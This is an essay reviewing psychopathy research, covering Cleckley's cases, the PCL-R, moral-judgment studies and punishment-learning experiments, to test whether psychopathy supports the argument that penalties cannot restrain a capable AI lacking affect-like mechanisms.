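# Psychopathy and punishment insensitivity as evidence on capability without restraint

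## Psychopathy, punishment and the argument about AI

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation of others with impulsive, antisocial conduct. It varies in degree, and at clinical levels it occurs in about 1% of the general population and up to 25% of prisoners, according to the review article *Psychopathy* (2021). Most research on it concerns crime and treatment. It also comes up in discussions of artificial intelligence, because many people with psychopathy can state a rule, name the penalty for breaking it and still break it, sometimes for little gain. If a person can have this ability without restraint, a machine might too.

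### Cleckley's patients

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described the puzzle in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), a book about his hospital patients, and in the encyclopedia article *Psychopathic Personality*. His typical patient reasons very well, affirms the moral code and can draw up excellent rules for himself. Yet he repeatedly loses his job, his friends and perhaps his family through acts that seem to have hardly any motive. He learns nothing important from punishments that would make most people change their behavior.

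One of the cases is a woman in her early twenties. Tests confirmed she was highly intelligent, and she did excellent work during the short periods when she applied herself. She also stole from her family, strangers and shops, often taking things she had no use for, and ran up bills large enough to put her father in serious financial difficulty. No punishment had influenced her "in the slightest degree". Yet she was seldom defiant. When caught in a lie, she usually admitted she was in the wrong, promised to reform, behaved well for a time and then started again. After several visits to the hospital, she wrote to her physician that she now understood herself and would succeed. Several relapses later, she was still giving her psychiatrist's name to employers, apparently sure of a glowing reference.

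Physicians had noticed such people long before. *Psychopathy*, an online teaching module from Noba, recounts that Philippe Pinel in France wrote in the early 1800s of "insanity without delirium", meaning episodes of recklessness and aggression in people whose minds seemed clear. The American Psychiatric Association's 1952 diagnostic manual included the failure to learn in its definition, with the phrase "profiting neither from experience nor punishment".

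Cleckley himself explained psychopathy by analogy with semantic aphasia, a language disorder in which a patient speaks fluent, often grammatical sentences that carry little or no meaning. The patient's speech has lost its connection to thought. Cleckley proposed that people with psychopathy can similarly express remorse, love and good intentions without the emotional experience that should accompany the words. He conceded that objective evidence could not yet establish this.

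Cleckley's case histories cannot settle the question, because he had no comparison group and a psychiatric hospital mostly sees people whose lives keep going wrong (although his book also described psychopaths with careers as physicians, professors and businessmen). The phrase "insensitive to punishment" also describes the young woman incompletely, since she gave up good positions as lightly as she risked penalties. Cleckley could find no strong desire or hope of adventure behind her running away from home at 18. Later researchers often describe something nearly opposite, a person for whom reward outweighs the threat of punishment. Gregory, Blair and colleagues (2015) call this reward dominance in *Punishment and psychopathy*, a brain-imaging study of violent offenders. Both kinds of person would repeat the conduct that got them into trouble, one because hardly anything moves them and the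 other because they want something too much to be deterred.

### Who counts as having psychopathy

Research on offenders relies heavily on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional file and scores each of 20 items 0 for no evidence, 1 for some or 2 for pervasive evidence, so totals run from 0 to 40. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) assigns eight items to Factor 1, which covers interpersonal and emotional traits, and ten to Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial traits. The other two items belong to neither factor.

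*Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* (Thomson, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2015) lists the Factor 1 traits as superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2 includes proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, poor behavioural controls, a lack of realistic long-term goals, juvenile delinquency and revocation of conditional release. The two factors correlate at only about .5, so people with the same total score can have quite different traits.

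An average person scores 5 or 6, according to the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*. Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy at 30 points in North America and 25 in Europe. The thresholds differ because Hare based his on North American prisoners, and European offenders score lower on average, as *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* explains. That study used German data and an even lower threshold of 20. Among 129 Finnish men who had set fires, Thomson and colleagues found 2 who reached 30 points and 19 who reached 25. Gregory and colleagues used the European threshold, and their psychopathy group scored between 26 and 30, so many of those men would not have met the North American one. Findings about "psychopaths" from two laboratories may therefore concern rather different people.

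The PCL-R also scores some of the behaviour that researchers want to explain. A man who loses his conditional release has broken the rules despite the threat of a sanction, and losing it raises his score. Impulsivity and unrealistic goals also add to the score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with psychopathy plan as well as anyone else. The checklist omits Cleckley's signs of good adjustment, such as the absence of nervousness. In *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (2010), the psychologist Christopher Patrick concludes that high scorers are more like the cold, exploitative criminals that some of Cleckley's contemporaries described than like Cleckley's own patients.

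In *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) split psychopathy into three traits to reconcile these pictures. Boldness combines social dominance, emotional resilience and a taste for risk. Meanness is the aggressive pursuit of what one wants without regard for others. Disinhibition is generally weak impulse control. On this model, a person with psychopathy is disinhibited and also bold, mean or both. The model is prominent, though *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, a meta-analysis, notes concerns about whether the model's questionnaires measure three separate traits.

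The model is useful for studying punishment because it separates two ways a threat might fail. Patrick traces boldness to a fearless disposition, so a bold person may understand a threat but not be afraid of it. A highly disinhibited person, in Patrick's account, lives in the present and does not adjust to past experience or likely outcomes. That person may be capable of fear but feel it at the wrong moment. Patrick ties disinhibition to the prefrontal cortex and other higher brain systems that guide and inhibit behaviour, and boldness to deeper structures such as the amygdala.

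Callous-unemotional traits in children are a combination of low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion that may precede adult psychopathy. Parents or teachers usually rate them. Children who are impulsive and badly behaved but not callous tend to have below-average intelligence and react to stress with strong emotion. Children who are both badly behaved and callous have average or better intelligence and little anxiety, and they learn less readily from punishment, as Noba reports. This is Cleckley's puzzle in children, but the evidence comes from comparisons between groups, which his case histories lacked.

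Antisocial personality disorder is a broader category than psychopathy, and the two are often confused. In 1980 the third edition of the American diagnostic manual replaced a description of psychopathy derived from Cleckley with a list of behaviours that clinicians could identify more consistently: repeated rule-breaking, impulsiveness, irresponsibility and aggression. Most people who meet these criteria do not have psychopathy. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (Chinchilla, Reidy and Kosson, 2026) uses a conservative estimate that one third of people with the disorder are high in psychopathic traits. The others can be very different emotionally, and Gregory and colleagues characterise men who have the disorder without psychopathy by unstable moods, anxiety and angry, reactive aggression. An experiment on "antisocial offenders" that does not separate these groups therefore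 reveals little about the effects of shallow emotion.

### Punishment and the errors it should prevent

Psychologists who study learning define reinforcement and punishment by their effects. Reinforcement is any outcome that makes the behaviour before it more likely, and punishment is any outcome that makes it less likely. If a boy tells more jokes in class because everyone laughed at his first one, the laughter was reinforcement. If a driver gets a ticket for parking outside the station and parks elsewhere from then on, the ticket was punishment. If she keeps parking there, the ticket was still a sanction, a penalty others impose for breaking a rule, but it was not punishment in this sense. Because punishment is defined by its effect, researchers choose outcomes that deter most people, such as electric shocks or losses of money or points, and look for people whose behaviour changes less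 than usual. Punishment insensitivity is that smaller change, whatever its cause.

Two kinds of mistake help show where learning has gone wrong. Passive avoidance means avoiding something unpleasant by doing nothing, as when a man lets his phone ring because he recognises a number that has brought a sales pitch every time he has answered. If he answers, he makes a passive avoidance error. He makes an omission error if he recognises the number of a client who always has paid work to offer and lets it ring.

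In laboratory versions, people learn by trial and error which stimuli to respond to and which to leave alone. According to *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, people with psychopathy often respond to stimuli that bring punishment but rarely miss the ones that bring reward. This pattern is informative because someone who had learned nothing should make both mistakes, but it has more than one possible explanation. The punishments may not register properly, or the person may simply be inclined to respond.

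### Three things people call emotion

The usual explanation for the missing restraint is missing emotion, but "emotion" can mean at least three things. One is a felt state, such as the dread of opening a letter from the tax office. Another is a bodily response, such as sweating, which changes how well the skin conducts electricity. Experimenters measure this change while a person waits for a shock or a loud noise, and *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* cites studies in which adult offenders with psychopathy showed smaller changes than others. The third is a signal in the brain that marks an option as good or bad based on past experience and so influences the choice.

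These three normally occur together. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* defines fear as the state that accompanies the expectation of a bad outcome and promotes avoidance and escape. But they can also occur separately. A nervous speaker may have sweaty palms and report feeling fine, and people may feel no particular dread of a restaurant that once made them ill but still avoid it. Most experiments measure only one of the three, and evidence that one is weak does not show that the others are.

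The distinction matters even more for machines. A language model has no bodily arousal, and whether any AI system feels anything is an open question, but engineers could build a value signal into a system, or the system could acquire one in training. "Affect-like mechanism" will therefore mean an internal signal that marks outcomes as good or bad and automatically influences choice across many situations, whether or not it is felt. "Affect" alone will mean emotion in the broad human sense, including arousal and feeling.

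### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument from psychopathy to AI runs as follows:

1. People with psychopathy reason normally.
2. Punishment restrains them poorly.
3. The cause is missing affect.
4. So reasoning alone does not produce restraint.
5. So consequences will not restrain a capable AI that lacks affect-like mechanisms.

The sections that follow test each of these steps, beginning with reasoning and moral judgment.

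The claim that people with psychopathy reason normally is the easiest to accept too quickly. Someone can score well on an intelligence test and talk sensibly in an interview yet have poor judgment about their own future, and Cleckley himself listed "extremely poor judgment" among his patients' traits. If the planning of people with psychopathy fails exactly when something tempting is at hand, their lack of restraint might be a reasoning problem.

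Most people in prison have kept offending despite earlier penalties, so to link punishment insensitivity to psychopathy, researchers have to show that prisoners with psychopathy respond to punishment less than other prisoners do, preferably in more than one kind of task. Such a result would still not show that they don't respond at all.

Psychopathic insensitivity to punishment may have causes other than missing affect. A person might be capable of fear but fail to notice a warning while focused on a goal, or notice it but update his expectations too slowly. Researchers also dispute whether the emotional deficit is real and how general it is.

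Step 4 is a modest claim, since one clear case of good reasoning without restraint would show that reasoning does not guarantee restraint. Step 5 is a broader claim that affect, or something that does the same job, is necessary for restraint, even in systems that did not evolve and that learned differently from a child. The strength of that claim depends on what counts as "affect-like". If any internal response to a penalty counts, then every system that learns from penalties already has the mechanism, and step 5 has almost no implications for real AI. If only felt emotion counts, the claim is strong, and nobody currently knows how to test a machine for felt emotion.

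## Reasoning and moral judgment in psychopathy

People with more psychopathic traits score very slightly lower on IQ tests, on average. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) pooled 94 studies of psychopathy and related disorders, with 46,784 participants. The average of 105 correlations between psychopathy and overall IQ was -.07. This result differs from Cleckley's account, which listed good intelligence among the marks of psychopathy, and from popular fiction, which turned the psychopath into a criminal mastermind such as Hannibal Lecter.

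### Intelligence, planning and self-control

With a correlation of -.07, a person's psychopathy score is almost useless for predicting their IQ. These scores could predict about half of 1% of the variation in IQ (the correlation squared). Someone with more psychopathic traits than 98% of people would have an expected IQ about 2 points below average, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15. In the more psychopathic half of a population, about 48% of people would be in the upper half for intelligence, compared with 50% if the two traits were unrelated.

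Some of the traits combined in the total score relate differently to IQ. Researchers often divide each factor of the PCL-R into two groups of items, called facets. Factor 1 splits into an interpersonal facet (charm, lying, manipulation) and an affective one (callousness, shallow emotion, lack of remorse). Factor 2 splits into a lifestyle facet and an antisocial one. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that IQ rose slightly with interpersonal traits (.14) and fell slightly with affective traits (-.16), while Factor 1 as a whole had no relationship with IQ (.01).

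The interpersonal result is shaky, because it only just reached statistical significance and disappeared when the researchers analysed verbal and non-verbal intelligence separately. The affective result held for both. This counts slightly against the argument about AI, which depends on examples of people who reason well and have little emotion, because shallow emotion was the trait associated with lower scores. But the difference is small enough that many callous people are still intelligent.

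IQ tests leave out much of what a person needs to carry out a plan. Executive functions are skills such as keeping information in mind, switching between tasks and suppressing a habitual response. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024), a meta-analysis of 50 studies with 5,694 participants from 12 countries, found small deficits in planning, inhibition and overall executive function. These deficits were associated with lifestyle and antisocial traits but not with interpersonal and affective traits, which were sometimes associated with better performance.

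Rodriguez, Allen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at that advantage in *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*. They gave 811 men four tasks: producing words that begin with a given letter, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, explaining proverbs, and moving disks between pegs to build a tower in as few moves as possible. Men with higher Factor 1 scores did better on the three verbal tasks. When the researchers analysed the facets separately, this advantage was associated with interpersonal traits but not affective traits. Men with more antisocial traits did worse on the colour task and the proverbs. No trait reliably predicted performance on the tower task, which was the closest to planning.

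All these effects were small. Psychopathic traits and age together accounted for 1% to 7% of the variation in the men's scores. The interpersonal advantage may also result largely from how the checklist is scored. Raters judge glibness and charm partly from an interview, so a man may score higher on those items simply because he talks well. Nothing in the results suggests that having little emotion makes people think more clearly.

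Psychopathy is traditionally associated with poor impulse control, and two simple tasks measure one form of this control. In a go/no-go task, a person presses a button for most stimuli but must hold back for a few. In a stop-signal task, the person starts to respond and must cancel the response when a signal appears. Gillespie, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Psychopathy and response inhibition*, combined 17 studies of these tasks with 1,394 participants and found a correlation of -.143 between psychopathy and inhibition. In the example above, about 45 of the 100 more psychopathic people would be in the better half at stopping themselves. Given such a small effect, Gillespie and colleagues doubt that poor inhibition is a central feature of psychopathy.

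Gillespie and colleagues also found no difference between psychopathic traits, whereas *Executive functions in psychopathy* tied the deficits to lifestyle and antisocial traits. With only 17 studies, they could easily have missed such a difference. In any case, the basic tasks measure whether people can stop when they know they should. The experimenter explains the rule at the start and mistakes usually go unpunished, so the results are weak evidence about whether a threat would make someone stop.

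Prison studies also mostly compare prisoners with other prisoners, and many exclude men with very low IQs or poor reading. In these samples, people with psychopathy do about as well as others on tests of reasoning. But the tests last minutes, in a quiet room, and the examiner sets the goal, so they do not measure the poor judgment Cleckley saw in how his patients ran their own lives. They also do not show how well a person would notice a warning while pursuing something he wanted, which other experiments address.

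### Reading other minds

A manipulator has to know what other people believe and want. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind and test it with stories, cartoons and photographs. In one common test, participants see only a person's eyes and choose the word that best describes what that person is thinking or feeling.

Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found a correlation of -.126 between the traits and task performance, another small deficit. The deficit was similar for tasks about thoughts and tasks about emotions. Interpersonal and affective traits went with slightly worse performance than lifestyle and antisocial traits did (-.130 against -.112), roughly the reverse of the pattern for executive functions. This difference was statistically significant but too small to matter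 much.

Song and colleagues also calculated each study's chance of detecting an effect of this size, and the median was about 22%. A study would need roughly 388 participants for an 80% chance, and many of the studies had fewer than 100. A small study that finds "no impairment" in psychopathy is therefore weak evidence that there is none. In prisons, other forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the average correlation was -.107, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

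Most of these tests ask people directly what someone else thinks. Lindsey Drayton and colleagues tested whether prisoners with psychopathy also take account of other people's perspectives when nobody asks them to. In their task, a cartoon figure stands in a room facing one wall. There are dots on that wall and sometimes on the wall behind the figure, where only the participant can see them. The participant reports either how many dots he sees or how many the figure sees.

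When the two numbers differ, most people become slower or less accurate at both versions. Their own view interferes when they report what the figure sees, and the figure's view, though irrelevant, seems to interfere when they report what they see themselves. Prisoners with psychopathy were as accurate as others about the figure's view when the task required it, and their own view interfered as usual. But they did not show the usual interference from the figure's view when reporting their own. Men who showed less of this interference tended to have more assault charges. According to Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the researchers, people with psychopathy seem to consider others' thoughts only when doing so serves a specific goal (Medical Xpress, 2018).

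That would be an important limit on a capability, since a person who can work out how a victim will feel may not do so unless he needs to know. Psychologists disagree, however, about what the dot task measures. In *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, arrows and two-coloured blocks also caused interference, although a human figure caused more. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* reports evidence from children and adults that people do not take the figure's perspective automatically. If the figure works partly as a pointer that draws the eye to one wall, Drayton's prisoners may have been ignoring an irrelevant cue rather than a person's perspective.

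People can also reach the same correct answers in different ways. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* discusses two brain-imaging studies in which people with psychopathy or callous-unemotional traits understood others' emotions as accurately as comparison groups but had unusual brain activity. In one, adolescents with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits showed a weaker amygdala response while they worked out how cartoon characters would feel. The researchers averaged activity over the whole trial, so the weaker response may have come from seeing the cartoon rather than from working out the answer.

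### Telling moral rules from conventions

A person could be clever and good at reading others and still not understand that hurting them is wrong. The best-known evidence for this comes from a task that researchers first used with children. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would not. They treat the rule against talking as a convention that an authority can change, and the rule against hitting as a moral rule that an authority can't change.

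In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this task to a small group of offenders with psychopathy. They did not reliably draw the distinction. Blair argued that they lacked empathy, so a victim's suffering gave them no special reason against an act, and they saw all rules as the same kind of rule.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that if people with psychopathy think hurting someone is merely against the rules, they should say it would be fine if the authorities allowed it. Blair's offenders made the opposite mistake, saying that even conventional violations would be wrong no matter who permitted them. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. They may instead have regarded all rules as moral ones.

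In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tried to remove the incentive to look virtuous. They gave 109 offenders a list of violations and told them that exactly half would be wrong even without a rule against them. An offender could therefore no longer make a good impression by calling everything wrong, since some of his answers would obviously be mistakes. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the men sorted the list, and the researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

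Levy objects that this version also changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they themselves thought, while Aharoni and colleagues in effect asked them to predict what most people would think. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community considers forbidden without believing that anyone should avoid them. The sorting was also easier because the men knew that half the items belonged in each group, and Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers. Men with more of the affective traits of psychopathy still did worse, which fits Blair's theory.

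This objection seems right. The experiment is good evidence that many people with psychopathy know which acts others consider morally wrong, but weaker evidence that they agree. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a more direct comparison. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and asked others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits were related to both people's own standards and their understanding of society's. These participants were not prisoners, and their traits may not resemble clinical psychopathy.

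### Choices in moral dilemmas

Other researchers have used dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In a standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that diverts it towards one. In a harder version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. One explanation is that they feel averse to direct physical violence. If so, people with shallow emotions should be more willing to push.

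Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), put 21 such dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal convictions. The offenders with psychopathy showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a separate stress test, unlike the other two groups, which suggests that their emotional responses were weaker. Yet all three groups were less willing to cause harm by direct physical contact than by other means, and their answers did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy understand the difference between right and wrong normally but do not care about it.

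The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. The psychopathy group had only 14 people, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference between groups. That group was more willing to cause harm in 8 of the 11 dilemmas in which harming one person would benefit others, although its answers varied too much for the difference to be reliable. The dilemmas also did not measure whether anyone cared. The researchers inferred indifference from the men's crimes and emotional profiles.

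The wording of the question also matters. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you" do it, which is a question about choice. A man might say he would push someone off a bridge even if he thinks it is wrong, or that he couldn't bring himself to even if he thinks it is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found a difference in what people would choose but none in what they judged acceptable. If that is correct, identical answers to "Would you?" do not directly measure moral knowledge.

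Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem. Others presented a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and asked people to rank the considerations that mattered. In those studies, people who gave more weight to self-interest and less to general ethical principles received lower scores for moral reasoning. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was .14. The correlation was .16 for sacrificial dilemmas and .10 for moral reasoning, though the .10 correlation was not statistically significant.

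Even .14 may be too high. Published studies averaged .18 and unpublished ones .03, so researchers may have been more likely to publish when they found a difference, although a formal test found no clear evidence of publication bias. The results also varied widely, with some studies finding more unusual judgments among people with psychopathic traits and others finding fewer. Unusual judgments are also not necessarily defective. The meta-analysis counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as the psychopathic answer, but many philosophers defend that choice.

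*Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four PCL-R facets had contrasting relationships with people's decisions in sacrificial dilemmas. These may partly cancel out, so a total score could show no relationship even when individual traits did. The dilemmas may also measure the wrong judgments. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any emotional response, and do not isolate judgments about causing distress.

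Marshall and colleagues found a somewhat clearer difference in what people consider relevant to morality. In a separate analysis with 4,294 participants, those with more psychopathic traits attached less importance to preventing harm (-.26) and to fairness (-.17), but their concern for loyalty to their group was not reliably lower. These results suggest that many people with psychopathic traits know that others condemn cruelty but attach less importance to it themselves.

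### Can someone judge an act wrong and not care?

Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that the mixed evidence is commonly read as a "puzzling dissociation" between normal moral knowledge and immoral behaviour. Philosophers were debating whether such a dissociation is possible long before these experiments. Motivational internalism, as Bromwich (2013) defines it, is the view that a person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Other motives can outweigh this one. Someone who believes she should visit her sick uncle may stay at home because she is tired, but on this view she must have some motivation to go.

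Externalists think a person can sincerely judge that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it, and they cite people with psychopathy and people with depression as real examples. If Cima and colleagues are right that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care, then psychopathy is such an example.

An internalist can answer that people with psychopathy do not really make moral judgments. When such a person calls theft "wrong", he may mean only that other people call it wrong, much as an atheist might explain that eating a certain food is a sin. This reply becomes circular if the only evidence that a judgment is insincere is that it fails to motivate, because then no example could count against internalism. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) makes a related argument, using patients who changed after brain damage, that internalism is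 either too weak to be interesting or strong enough for evidence to refute it.

Levy's version of the reply avoids the circularity because he does not infer insincerity from the lack of motivation. He predicts that people with psychopathy, if asked the right questions and given no reason to make a good impression, would deny that some moral rules are binding on them. Researchers could test this claim about what they believe. Aharoni and colleagues removed the reason to make a good impression, but in doing so they stopped asking the men for their own opinions, so their experiment does not settle whether Levy is right.

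The philosophers Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett challenge the dissociation on different grounds. They argue that people with psychopathy may solve abstract problems well but are poor at practical reasoning, the kind used to decide what to do. Both defend forms of rationalism, the view that moral judgment and motivation depend fundamentally on reason. Their argument answers the objection that psychopathy is a counterexample to rationalism because people with it lack emotion and morality while their reason seems intact.

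Practical reasoning requires a person to find a route to a goal, notice when two goals conflict, give one of them up, and treat next year's interests as a reason to act today. Maibom connects these abilities to morality through Kant, who thought that we test an action by asking whether we could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle. Someone who cannot keep his own aims consistent over time is poorly equipped to apply that test. Cleckley's young woman fits this description, since she showed about as little concern when she ruined her own prospects as when she stole from her family.

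Kennett also compares psychopathy with autism. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking but care a great deal about fairness and doing the right thing. She takes this to show that moral concern can come from a commitment to acting on good reasons rather than from empathy. She and Cordelia Fine also discuss the dispute over internalism in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*.

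The comparison supports rationalism less if autistic people lack only one kind of empathy. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, includes a study of 110 adults in which psychopathic traits were associated with less sharing of other people's feelings but not with worse perspective-taking. Autistic traits showed the reverse pattern. An autistic person's moral concern might therefore come from an intact emotional response to others, as opponents of rationalism would expect.

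The test results also give Maibom and Kennett only limited support. The deficits in planning and inhibition are small, and *Executive functions in psychopathy* links them to the impulsive and antisocial traits. If poor practical reasoning caused moral indifference, callous people should reason badly, but on these tests they mostly don't. A rationalist can answer that puzzles with disks and pegs don't measure whether a person takes his own future seriously. Levy argues that people with psychopathy have a deficit in "mental time travel", the ability to imagine oneself in the past or the future. A person with that deficit might plan a robbery competently without thinking about the prison sentence.

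Whether that counts as bad reasoning depends partly on what "reason" means. Suppose a man knows that he will probably go to prison if he commits another robbery, agrees that prison would be terrible for him, and is unmoved. He has the facts right and has drawn every relevant inference. A Kantian will still call him irrational, because he ignores a reason he accepts. A follower of David Hume, who thought that reason alone moves nobody, will say that the man's reasoning is sound and that he lacks a desire or a feeling. If the Kantian is right, people with psychopathy do not reason normally, so their behaviour cannot show that good reasoning fails to produce restraint.

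The case also separates Blair's explanation from the others, because a lack of empathy could explain a man's indifference to his victim's pain but not his carelessness about his own. To find out whether psychopathy involves this carelessness, experimenters need tasks in which a bad choice hurts only the person who makes it.

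## Learning to withhold a punished response

The psychologist David Lykken built a task of this kind for his doctoral dissertation, which he published in 1957 as *A Study of Anxiety in the Sociopathic Personality*. He made a 20-step electrical maze out of pinball-machine parts. At each step, a man chose one of four levers. The correct lever moved him to the next step, and one of the three wrong levers gave him a strong electric shock. Each man went through the same maze 20 times, so he could gradually memorise the route.

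Lykken's maze set two tasks at once, as Blain (1974) explains in the doctoral thesis *Avoidance-Learning Deficits in Criminal Offenders*. The obvious task was to learn the correct levers. The hidden task was to avoid the shocks, which a man could do by making only errors that went unpunished. Lykken did not tell the men this was possible, because men instructed to avoid the shocks might have done so for the satisfaction of doing well and not because they feared the pain.

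Lykken compared prisoners who fitted Cleckley's description of psychopathy with other prisoners and with people who were not criminals. All the groups learned the correct route equally fast. The other groups also learned to avoid the shocks, but the prisoners with psychopathy did not. According to *SPR Award, 1998*, a tribute to Lykken's career (Fowles, 1998), he concluded that they fail to become anxious before a punishment, which became known as the low-fear hypothesis.

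These prisoners learned the route normally, so a general difficulty with learning cannot explain the result. Greed cannot easily explain it either, because the shocked lever was always a wrong one and the men gave up nothing by avoiding it. But a man concentrating hard on finding the right lever might not have noticed which of the wrong ones hurt, in which case the problem would be attention rather than fear.

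Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané repeated the experiment in 1964 with the same result. They also found that an injection of adrenaline reduced the deficit, at least temporarily. The prisoners could therefore learn where the shocks were when their bodily state was different.

### Shock, disapproval and money

In 1970 Frank Schmauk used a modified version of the maze to compare three penalties. When they pressed the punished lever, some men got a shock, others heard the experimenter say "wrong", and the rest lost money. Schmauk also measured how much the men sweated before they pressed a lever.

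Arnett, Howland and colleagues (1993) report in *Autonomic Responsivity During Passive Avoidance in Incarcerated Psychopaths* that prisoners with psychopathy and low anxiety did worse than the comparison group at avoiding shocks and disapproval, and sweated less beforehand. When the punishment was losing money, the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

This result would change what "insensitive to punishment" means. If parents ground a teenager who would rather stay at home anyway, his carrying on as before doesn't show that he can't learn from punishment, only that he doesn't mind this penalty. Schmauk's prisoners may likewise have learned normally from outcomes they disliked, but disliked fewer outcomes than most people do. Premise 2 would then hold for only some penalties. Premise 3, that affect is missing, would also need rewording, because the men apparently did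 respond physically to the prospect of losing something they valued.

Schmauk's experiment is too weak to establish this. He identified psychopathy with a questionnaire scale that has doubtful validity among offenders, as Arnett and colleagues point out, and his comparison group was not in prison. The second problem is especially serious when the punishment is losing money, because prisoners usually have little of it and a small loss may matter more to them than to free men, whether or not they have psychopathy. Prisoners may also care less about a psychologist's disapproval. Schmauk could have found much the same pattern by comparing prisoners without psychopathy to people outside prison.

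Later experiments compared prisoners with and without psychopathy, and using loss of money as the penalty did not reliably remove the deficit. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, found that prisoners with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than other prisoners when they could both win and lose money, but did as well as the others when they could only lose it. The type of penalty therefore does not fully explain the deficit, and whether the person is pursuing a reward may matter more.

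### Gains and losses of different sizes

If people with psychopathy are only a little less responsive to punishment, a large penalty should still deter them more than a small one. Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*. They showed 19 men with psychopathy and 21 comparison men a series of numbers, and the men chose whether to respond to each one. Depending on the number, responding won or lost 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points. The men had to learn by trial and error which numbers won points and which lost them.

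The men with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors. The size of the loss affected the comparison men's performance but made no detectable difference to the men with psychopathy. They were apparently no better at learning not to respond to a number that lost them 2,000 points than to one that lost them a single point.

The size of the reward affected both groups' responses to the numbers that won points, where the possible mistake was failing to respond (an omission error). The men with psychopathy could evidently tell large amounts from small ones and cared enough about the game for the difference to influence them, which makes it harder to dismiss the result as boredom.

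A simple inclination to respond could explain why these men made more passive avoidance errors, but not why the size of the loss made no difference. But in groups of about 20, an effect can easily reach statistical significance in one group and miss it in the other by chance. The experiment is decent evidence that losses affected these men less, and much weaker evidence that the size of a loss did not affect them at all.

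Two years later, Blair, Morton and colleagues (2006), in *Impaired decision-making on the basis of both reward and punishment information*, used a task that did not require participants to withhold a response. (The first author is K.S. Blair, not the James Blair of the moral-rules experiment, although James Blair worked on both this study and the 2004 one.) The researchers recruited 21 men with psychopathy and 19 comparison men from high-security prisons in England. The groups had similar scores on two intelligence tests.

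Each man saw pictures of two everyday objects, such as a duck and a shoe, and had to click on one. The computer had randomly given each of ten objects a fixed value, from a gain of 1,600 points to a loss of 1,600. After each click, the man saw what he had won or lost, but not what the other object would have brought. A pair could have two gains, two losses, or one of each. Choosing the object with the lower value counted as an error.

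| Choice | Errors, men with psychopathy | Errors, comparison men |
|---|---|---|
| Between two losses | 22.4% | 8.9% |
| Between a gain and a loss | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Between two gains | 13.3% | 8.4% |

The difference was clearest when both objects lost points, at about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. A tendency to respond cannot explain it, because every choice required a click, and no time limit put hasty men at a disadvantage. The comparison men found choices between losses about as easy as choices between gains, so choosing between losses was not harder for everyone.

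The men with psychopathy also did worse when both objects won points. That does not fit the idea that they have trouble only with punishment, or the suggestion that they are unusually good at learning from reward. However, the differences on the other two kinds of choice are less certain, because they were significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction and so sets a lower bar.

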